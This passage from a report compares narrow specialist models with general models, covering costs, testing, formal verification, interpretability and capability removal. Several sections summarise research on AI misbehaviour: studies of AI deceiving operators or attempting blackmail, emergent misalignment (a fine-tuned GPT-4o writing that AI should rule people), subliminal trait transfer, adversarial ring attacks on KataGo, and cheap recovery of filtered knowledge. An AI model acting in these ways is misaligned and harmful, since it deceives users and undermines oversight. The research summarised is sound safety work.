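The fixed cost now consists almost entirely of people's time. With the minute-long training described by Deng and colleagues, chip time costs a few cents, and having teacher models write 2,400 examples might cost a dollar or two. At an assumed $80 an hour, $2,000 buys 25 hours of a programmer's time. These might go to writing and correcting the generator (12 hours), labelling 200 real letters for a test (5), comparing trained versions (3) and connecting the specialist to the company's software (5). Twenty such specialists would cost $40,000. For an easy task, an employee might write a description, inspect the generated examples and run a short test in five hours, which lowers the fixed cost to about $400.

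Li and colleagues' spending gives a realistic price for the general model. They paid roughly $2,270, excluding grading, for 161,520 answers from their 13 leading models, or 1.4 cents per answer. Their questions were hard and used about 6,400 tokens each on average, so the price was about $2.20 per million tokens. At that price, a claim letter with its instruction and a short answer, which might use 1,000 tokens in total, would cost $0.0022.

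The specialist's cost per call depends mainly on how many calls its chip handles an hour. A rented H100 at $3.39 an hour has to handle about 34,000 calls an hour for each to cost $0.0001. At 2,000 calls an hour, each costs $0.0017. If a tenth of calls fall back to the general model, the specialist saves money only above about 1,700 calls an hour, around the clock. An insurance company is unlikely to have that many letters. It should either run the specialist on a computer it already owns, since a model with 0.6 billion parameters is small enough, or let many adapters share one chip.

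The table shows how the break-even point changes with these figures. The costs of the general model and the specialist are per call.

| Case | Fixed cost | Fallback share | General model | Specialist | Break-even calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | $2,000 | 10% | $0.0020 | $0.0001 | 1.2 million |
| Claim letters at 2026 prices | $2,000 | 10% | $0.0022 | $0.0001 | 1.1 million |
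| Many unfamiliar letters | $2,000 | 62% | $0.0022 | $0.0001 | 2.7 million |
| Underused rented chip | $2,000 | 10% | $0.0022 | $0.0017 | 7.1 million |
| Easy task, little testing | $400 | 10% | $0.0022 | $0.0001 | 213,000 |
| Task with long answers | $2,000 | 10% | $0.0140 | $0.0001 | 160,000 |

The 62 percent fallback share is roughly how often Saeed and colleagues' small model declined unfamiliar inputs. The other figures, except the general model's 2026 prices and the chip rent, are assumptions, so the results are only rough guides. They probably also favour the specialist, because a company can handle simple letters with a general model that costs less than the average of these 13.

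A specialist used forty times a month would need more than 2,000 years to reach 1.1 million calls. Popular online services can reach that number quickly. Deng and colleagues' public translator between plain English and the typical style of the Claude models handled 100,747 requests in its first 12 days. At that pace, it would pass 1.1 million in about four months.

A narrow model recovers its fixed cost soonest on tasks where the general model has to reason at length. In Davis and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per hard Sudoku, so a small network with a fixed cost of $2,000 would break even after about 1,400 puzzles. An ordinary program would still be cheaper than the network.

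### Upkeep as tasks change

The formula treats the fixed cost as a single payment, but the insurance company would have to keep paying. Departments merge, garages redesign their invoices, and accountants change their rules. Each change may require new training examples, another training run and another test on real inputs.

Suppose each specialist needs two hours of upkeep a month, which costs $160. If it saves $0.0019 per letter, it has to handle about 85,000 letters a month to cover that cost. At 200,000 letters a month, it saves $216 after upkeep, and the company recovers the initial $2,000 in a little over nine months. If the task changes so much after six months that the programmer has to start again, the company will have lost money on it. Upkeep for twenty specialists would take 40 hours a month, about a quarter of a full-time job.

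Sharma and Mehta recommend even closer supervision, with adapters retrained weekly on logged failures. A new version should first run on a copy of the live requests without affecting real records. Once it is in use, the system should return to the old version automatically if responses slow down, the share of correctly formatted answers drops by more than two percentage points, or the share of tool calls that run without error drops by more than three. These precautions are sensible, but Sharma and Mehta don't test whether the limits are well chosen, and a specialist that keeps producing wrong dates in the correct format would not trigger a return to the old version.

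General models need some upkeep too. When a provider withdraws a version, the company has to test all twenty instructions on the next one. But when a rule changes, the company usually only has to write a new sentence in the instruction and spend an afternoon checking it on a few dozen invoices.

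## Testing and verifying a narrow model

The company has to check every new version of a specialist before relying on it. Michaud and colleagues list easier verification among the possible benefits of narrow AI, but how much easier a specialist is to check than a general model depends on what the company wants to know. A few lines of code can limit what a model is able to do, but nobody can yet fully explain how even a small language model reads a letter.

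### Restricting the outputs

Suppose the email specialist sorts messages into five departments. The software around it can accept the five department names and pass anything else to an employee. Each email then has six possible results, whatever the model's weights contain. This would be true even if the model had learned how to break into a computer.

Some specialists have to return more than a label. One that settles small claims might write a command consisting of the word PAY, a policy number and an amount. A parser, a program that checks whether text follows a fixed grammar, can reject anything else. Further rules can require that the policy exists and that the amount is at most $5,000. With 100,000 policies and whole-dollar amounts, this leaves 500 million possible commands, but each is a payment of at most $5,000 to a customer. A hundred wrong payments could still cost $500,000, so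 the company also needs a daily limit.

Restricting the model's output in software is the most reliable form of control available to the company, but it doesn't require a specialist model. If the same software accepts only five department names from GPT-5, each email still has six possible results. The task makes this restriction possible, and it works as well for a large model as for a small one. It no longer applies if someone runs the model without the software.

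Restrictions are much weaker for phone-call summaries, because a program can't check whether a summary is accurate. Any restricted system can also still produce a wrong label, so the company has to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Testing on samples

Suppose a specialist fails on a fraction p of the inputs its generator writes. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so if the specialist passes all n tests, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Three hundred tests without a failure support a rate below 1 percent, and three million support one below one in a million. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one test fails and 6.3/n if two fail.

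Generated tests are cheap because the script already stores the correct answers. At the $0.0001 per call assumed earlier, three million tests cost $300, compared with $6,600 on a general model at $0.0022 per call. The programmer has to test each version of the specialist on new letters. If the specialist has trained on letters it failed, passing a test on those same letters is weak evidence that it can handle others.

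The result applies only to the generator distribution, because the calculation assumes that each test is a random draw from the inputs whose failure rate it estimates. Running more than three million tests wouldn't reveal failures on letters the script can't write. Suppose one real letter in 200 is handwritten and the script produces only typed ones. If the specialist misread every handwritten letter, its real failure rate would be 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the limit from the test. The test also treats the script's stored answers as correct, so it can't reveal a mistaken rule such as the one that flags monthly rent invoices as duplicates.

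Testing on a random sample of real letters avoids both problems, but someone has to label the letters. At the earlier assumption of 200 letters in five hours, a test with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1.5 percent. Supporting a claim that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 letters and 75 hours of labeling. For one in a million, the labeling would take nearly forty years of full-time work.

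### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove a statement about every input in a stated region, including untested ones. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. These networks are specialists in this report's sense because a program produced all the correct outputs they were trained on.

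Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It receives five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and it scores five possible instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It chooses the instruction with the lowest score. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

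A proof of this property covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the region. It doesn't show that the network outputs the best turn or that the aircraft will miss each other. Proving either would also require a mathematical model of how both aircraft move.

For example, suppose a verification tool has to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5 when its input x is between −1 and 1. The network's first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its second does the same with −x, and the network adds the two results. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the tool's first estimate of the maximum is 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The tool then splits the range at zero. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, and when x is positive, the second does. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

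Large networks may need an enormous number of splits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all cases quickly. Tools for large networks are therefore usually designed so that they may leave some questions undecided but should never prove a false statement.

The yearly competition for neural network verification tools shows how much they have improved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some ACAS Xu checks originally took days and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Its main track contained 3,373 problems on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, leaving 209 problems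 unsolved.

The size of a network matters less than its design and the region that the proof has to cover:

| Networks | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state within fixed limits |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is correct throughout a small region around a sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice follows a rule under certain flight conditions |
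| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

The largest network in the table classifies photographs, but each proof about it covers only small changes to one photograph. Only the small control networks, which take two to six numbers as input, have proofs that cover their whole range of inputs. A company told that tools can handle 138 million parameters should therefore ask whether the proofs cover all inputs or only small changes to one.

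The high success rate also depends on the choice of networks. The designers of the vision-transformer problems used only two or three layers to make verification possible, and the resulting models classify about 60 percent of images correctly. Another set of image networks was trained to be easier to verify. The best of these labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly, but the winning tool could prove for only 66 percent that the label would stay correct after small changes to the image.

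The tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to write out its proofs so that another program can check them. Until then, a company should probably run two independent tools before relying on a proof.

### What proofs could cover at the insurance company

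The sentence classifiers are the competition's closest match to the company's email router. One of them recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded and misspelled each sentence, then found the smallest range for each number that included all the versions. The tool has to prove that the classifier gives the correct label to every point within these ranges. This is useful, but it doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the ranges. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

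Proofs about text are much harder because there are so many possible texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a claim about all inputs is practical to verify only if a compact rule, such as the grammar of a fixed form, describes those inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token texts, and a method that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all.

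Tools can prove some narrower statements about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about how the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model, combine information from different words when the input changes slightly. These proofs don't show that the model's final answer is right. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the company's claim-letter specialist has about five times as many. Nobody has a formal definition of "the accident date" that would cover every letter a customer might write.

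The duplicate-invoice specialist is a better candidate for proof if it is a small network that receives only a few numbers. The company could try to prove, for example, that it never flags two invoices whose amounts differ by more than 10 percent. Putting that rule in ordinary code after the network would be simpler and would guarantee the same result without a proof.

Proving something about each specialist separately doesn't prove that the router chooses the right one, and verifying them together has been difficult. One of the competition's applications, a database index, used one network to choose which of several others should handle a request. Its designers replaced these with a single larger network because verification tools either didn't support the switching or couldn't handle it conveniently. The competition's new file format may reduce this problem because it allows statements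 about several networks at once.

### Explaining how a network computes its answers

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure that a trained network follows. Such an explanation could reveal how a specialist will behave on inputs that the tests missed. It can also shorten a proof of the model's performance, as *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) showed with very small transformers.

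Each of the 151 models had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and was trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned a simple method. They give more weight to larger numbers, with the weight multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number with the most weight.

The model has only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. This proves an average accuracy of 99.92 percent. Gross and colleagues then used their understanding of the method to write shorter proofs. One checks only lists with at most three different numbers and uses those results to bound the errors on all other lists. It needs about four million times less computation but guarantees only 95.3 percent accuracy. An even shorter proof guarantees about 70 percent.

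The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof must assume these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, though they almost never do. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case grows quickly as more parts of the network contribute to it, which is a serious obstacle for larger models. A few thousand random tests would probably support a figure above 99 percent for the same model, but with 95 percent confidence instead of certainty.

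Later work has extended such proofs to networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock, and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle to applying them to larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) automatically checks claims about small parts of transformers, but explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. The researchers built parts they could verify after failing to find suitable ones in trained models.

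Developers can also train a network to be easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

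One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. It detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the end. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and lead the model to use the wrong number of brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

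This is the best evidence here that reading a network can reveal failures that ordinary testing might miss. If the invoice script produced no invoices longer than 20 lines, testing the model on those invoices could not reveal a fault that appears at 200 lines, but someone who understood the circuit might predict it.

The method takes a lot of time and computing power, however. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, and those circuits covered only small parts of what the models do. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. If the same ratio applied to a $36 training run, the sparse version would cost $3,600 to $36,000. Gao and colleagues also have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse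 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large share of individual weights in sparse models have an understandable role, but far fewer do in ordinary models. The company's specialists are adapted from an ordinary Qwen model, so they are harder to interpret.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is about as narrow as a system can be. It can only place a stone or pass, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. It plays far better than any person, but in 2022 researchers found a way to beat it reliably.

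Researchers trained an attacker program solely to find mistakes in KataGo, a Go program. The attacker won 97 percent of its games against one strong version of KataGo. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateur players can easily beat the attacker, so it didn't win by playing better Go. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo didn't detect the danger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attack worked even when KataGo used ten million steps of search for each move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

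In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions with such rings to its training. The improved program defended well against the original attacker, but a new attacker, trained with 6 percent of the computing power used for KataGo, won 91 percent of games with a different trick. After the developer added examples of the newer attacks, another version of the ring attack still won 56 percent of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

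For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the attackers from earlier rounds. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. It won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move, more than enough for superhuman play. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and the new program also lost to ring attacks.

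The defences stopped known attacks, and the defender from the nine rounds was harder to beat than the original KataGo when it searched more. But the programs learned to resist one version of the attack without learning the general idea, which a person can explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely explore such positions. If so, the weakness came from a gap in the generated data, which adding examples only partly closed.

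These results limit what the company can conclude from random tests. A failure rate of one in a million on generated letters is little help if a dishonest customer can keep changing a letter until the specialist approves it. The Go attackers had a major advantage because they could run KataGo's network on any position as often as they liked. The company can make attacks harder by keeping its specialist private and limiting how often a customer can resubmit a claim. If someone still finds a weakness, the $5,000 limit on each payment and the separate limit on the daily total cap the loss.

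### Marcus's claim about specialised systems

In October 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in the New York Times that developers should stop using general-purpose models for everything. In a passage reprinted as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he cites studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or attempted blackmail. He writes that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's self-driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

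He is right about AlphaFold if "that way" means deceiving or threatening people. The program returns the positions of atoms, so it can't send a threat. Waymo's software controls a car, which makes blackmail similarly implausible, but a driving error can kill someone. Limiting a system's actions rules out some kinds of harm but leaves others as serious as before. KataGo, a Go program, still makes moves that no competent player would. Siddiqui and colleagues note that researchers have found exploitable behaviour even in task-specific systems.

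Marcus's argument applies much less well to the specialists the company would adapt from a language model. The one that summarizes phone calls writes free text, and its weights may contain abilities from pretraining that the task never uses. Marcus seems to think the problem lies in language models. He said at an event in December 2025 that "you can't really align them", as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). If he is right, giving such a model a narrow job doesn't solve the problem, although restricting its outputs may prevent the worst consequences.

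### Auditing fifty specialists or one general model

Suppose a larger insurer with fifty tasks is choosing between fifty specialists with a router and one general model with fifty instructions. The specialists don't reduce the basic work of measuring accuracy, because someone still has to collect real examples of each task and decide the correct answers. With 200 examples per task, this takes 250 hours and costs $20,000 at $80 an hour. The insurer can use the same examples to test both systems.

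With fifty tests, the insurer also can't be 95 percent confident that all the results are right if it is only 95 percent confident in each one. One solution is to require 99.9 percent confidence in each test, which changes the limit from 3/n to about 6.9/n. To support a failure rate below 1.5 percent for every task, the insurer then needs 460 examples of each instead of 200, which raises the labelling cost to $46,000.

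The insurer could instead check the final answers to a random sample of all its live requests. This tests the router and the specialists together, and finding no errors in 3,000 requests would be evidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But a task that accounts for one request in 5,000 would probably not appear in the sample, so its specialist could fail every time without the test detecting it.

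The two systems differ more in the rest of the work:

| Part of the audit | Fifty specialists and a router | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Test the router wherever tasks share an inbox | Test the same choice if the model makes it |
| Abilities outside the task list | Check each training script, or the pretrained model that the specialists share | Open-ended tests of one very capable model |
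| Internal explanation | At least fifty circuits, some of them in small networks | Far too many circuits to examine |
| One rule changes | Retest one specialist | Retest one instruction |
| The underlying model changes | Retest every specialist built on it | Retest all fifty instructions |

If the specialists are adapters on one small pretrained model, the insurer can examine the shared model once but still has to test each adapter. If developers trained the specialists from scratch, an auditor has to read fifty scripts, which is tedious but possible. Tracing even one circuit per specialist would take fifty working days at the pace of Gao and colleagues, and probably longer in ordinary networks.

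Narrow models give their operator clearly more control over when changes happen. An insurer that stores its own 50 models can replace one and leave the other 49 unchanged, whereas a new version of a general model may affect every task at once.

The developer of a general model, outside researchers and thousands of customers all look for faults in it, and some publish what they find. An insurer that replaces it with fifty narrow models may be their only user, so it has to find their faults itself or pay someone else to do it.

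## Which capabilities narrow training keeps out of a model

What a specialist can do besides its task depends mainly on how its developers made it:

| Method | What the weights contain besides the task | How someone could get other abilities out |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on a script's examples | Only what those examples teach | Train what is in effect a new model |
| Training from scratch on a teacher's text | Whatever else the text happens to teach | Usually the same, if the text stays on its subject |
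| Adding an adapter to a pretrained model | Everything the pretrained model learned | Detach the adapter |
| Fine-tuning all the weights of a pretrained model | Most of what it learned | Retrain it briefly |
| Pruning a general model | Often traces of other skills | Retrain it briefly, with varying success |

### What remains in the weights

The Sudoku network is the clearest case of narrow training keeping capabilities out of a model. It trained on 1,000 puzzles and their solutions, 162,000 cells in total, plus reshuffled copies that add only information about which changes leave a Sudoku valid. It could not learn about chemistry or persuasion from this data, and it couldn't express such knowledge anyway because it can only fill cells with digits. Anyone who wanted a chemistry model would do better to download one than to retrain this network.

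Even so, a model can be useful in a field that is absent from its training data. TabPFN was trained on generated tables that contain no chemistry, but it can predict missing measurements in a user's table of compounds because that table contains the chemical data it needs.

A teacher model that writes claim letters may mention medicines, locks or solvents, and nobody will read every letter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. GPT-2 was trained on far more text than the insurance company would generate, but the company should still search the letters for unwanted subjects.

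Knowledge that the teacher has but doesn't write down seems less of a problem if the student starts from random weights. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed certain knowledge in a model and then trained a new network on its outputs. The new network performed about as well as one trained only on harmless data. The models had at most 500 million parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

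By contrast, fine-tuning a general model rarely changes its underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, according to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). An adapter is literally a wrapper in this sense, because it adds new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The insurance company's choice of base model limits the danger. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters knows far less than a leading general model, and anyone can already download it, so a thief who stole the claim-letter specialist would gain little beyond the ability to read claim letters. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow task adds almost no protection.

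Pruned models lie in between. In the pruned networks of Michaud and colleagues, the unwanted skill often returned, and did so within 1,000 steps of retraining. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived pruning. Relearning speed is therefore a useful test of whether a capability is absent or only suppressed, and most of the experiments below rely on it.

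### Why control through data may not be enough

Siddiqui and colleagues describe three layers of capability control (the training data, the learning process and the surrounding system). They consider controlling the training data the most robust for models that anyone can download, because users can bypass or undo the other two. But they give several reasons for not relying on data alone.

Filtering a large collection of training data is difficult because nobody can reliably trace capabilities back to particular examples. The insurance company's script avoids filtering, but it requires a complete list of the abilities the model should have, and nobody can write that list in advance.

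Much knowledge has both good and bad uses. Virology helps people develop vaccines and could also help someone make a pathogen. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so removing one may damage the other. This matters little for a narrow model that sorts invoices, since the whole field can be left out, but it could matter for one that processes injury claims, which needs some medical knowledge, such as what a fractured wrist is.

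Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that a large model may reconstruct removed knowledge by combining harmless facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how often this happens in practice as an open question.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on children's stories with certain topics left out, such as stories about deadlines. The model still predicted the text of deadline stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65 percent of its training. Most of what makes such a story predictable also appears in other stories. Technical facts are probably harder to work out from text on related topics, but leaving out a topic doesn't remove all of a model's ability in it.

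The Sudoku network contains nothing it could use to reconstruct chemistry, so this objection applies mainly to general models and to specialists adapted from them. For these models, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend controls in the surrounding system, which can block a harmful output regardless of how the model produced it.

Some researchers think removal is futile because knowledge in large models is too interconnected. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal still stops most attackers if recovering the capability takes more resources than they have. This is a good reason to attempt removal, but it makes the amount of resources needed for recovery the most important number to know.

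### General models trained on filtered data

A developer could also leave dangerous subjects out of a general model's training data and keep everything else. Users would still have one model for all their tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this as an effective way to limit knowledge about biological and cyber attacks, but adds that experiments with it can be expensive and error-prone.

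O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two keywords from a list, which removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. In the last stage of training, a milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and removed about 5 percent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

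O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on published multiple-choice questions that serve as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers got 46 percent of these right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated subjects or common-sense reasoning.

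The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might fine-tune a model on its own documents. The safeguard quickly failed in models where the developers had only suppressed the dangerous knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. If the insurance company fine-tuned a general model on claim letters, it could therefore undo the model's safeguards by accident, but it couldn't give the model dangerous knowledge it had never learned.

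The filtered models still answered well when the request included a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with access to a search engine may therefore be much less limited than one relying only on its own knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false information about the removed subjects. This often raised its test score, perhaps because the false text still made the model familiar with the field and better at guessing.

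The protection is weaker in absolute terms than the comparison with other safeguards suggests. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. They took theirs from collections and tests that covered several fields and had cost more than $200,000 to make. But once somebody has made such a collection, others may be able to copy it for free.

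### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a history book has one page about cholera treatments, a document filter must keep or drop the entire book, while a token filter can hide the medical passages and keep the rest. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. A classifier identified the medical tokens, and the most effective version of the method replaced each one with a blank marker.

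The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model matched an ordinary one trained with about one 30th of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and had no measurable loss in other subjects.

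Undoing the token filter took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing a leading unlearning method. After the same refusal training, the filtered model also refused twice as many medical questions as an ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. This is evidence that a model doesn't have to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse it, though medicine is a much broader subject than most developers would want to remove.

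The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work in which filtering niche scientific topics gave no durable protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

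A specialist model trained from scratch lacks knowledge of every subject missing from its generated data, including subjects that nobody considered dangerous, while a filtered general model lacks only what its developers thought to remove. This is the main advantage of narrow training for capability control, and it disappears when the specialist starts from someone else's pretrained model.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

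Filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier used by O'Brien and colleagues is set to find 98 percent of hazardous documents, 56 percent of the documents it flags are harmless. The paper tests a method that tolerates such errors better, in which the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training.

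During training, documents clearly about the unwanted subject change only the reserved weights. Training switches those weights off for documents clearly about other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents whose subject is uncertain can change any weight. Unlabelled documents about the unwanted subject still mainly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights already contained the relevant knowledge. With data filtering, by contrast, the whole network can learn from any document the filter misses.

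Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same level in other subjects. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after conventional unlearning. It also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering, but that filtering removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

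Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and four small modules that could be switched off instead of deleted, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A provider could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. With a module off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject, as did models with up to 5 billion parameters in tests. One training run replaced five, so it cost a fifth as much as training a separate filtered model for each combination of subjects they wanted.

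They tested resistance with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability, as with filtered models. The modules also protect against misuse only while the provider keeps control of them, because someone who steals the complete model gets all four.

Roland and colleagues also tried putting each sensitive subject into a LoRA adapter on a base model that had never seen those subjects. When the training text was correctly labelled, the adapters controlled the subjects about as well as their modules did. The insurance company does the reverse, putting the harmless skill in the adapters and leaving everything else in the base model. Adapters can control capabilities, but only if the developer first trains the base model on data that excludes the sensitive subjects.

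*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model made up of many sub-networks, called experts. The method moves that knowledge into added experts, which the developer can then delete. If this proves as hard to undo as filtering, it would help companies that can't afford to pretrain a base model.

### How narrow training can change broad behaviour

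All of these methods concern what a model can do. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a general model behaves in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with security holes, without any warning. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or wrote that AI should rule over people, in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and about 6 percent of the time on a larger set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

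The effect depended on what the examples implied about the model's intentions. The same kind of code didn't cause it when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A plausible explanation is that secretly giving people bad code fits a malicious character, and that fine-tuning strengthened this character as a whole because the model had already learned about such characters from its pretraining text.

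Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Training a very small adapter was enough to produce it. The insurance company's specialists are about the same size, so the company can't assume they are too small to be affected.

Two conditions therefore seem necessary: a pretrained model with some general behaviour to change, and training examples that suggest bad intentions or disregard for the user. A Sudoku network doesn't meet the first condition, and a specialist that extracts dates from letters probably doesn't meet the second, because correctly extracted dates suggest neither bad intentions nor disregard.

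The effect can occur even when a rule-based program generates the training data. Suppose the company adapts a model to answer customers, and its script includes a template that falsely tells them the deadline for appeals has passed. Although a program wrote every example, the examples still show the model deceiving people. The company should check what its generated answers would imply about a person who gave them. Where the task allows, restricting the specialist's outputs also limits the harm it can do.

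### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also take on its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Harmful behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

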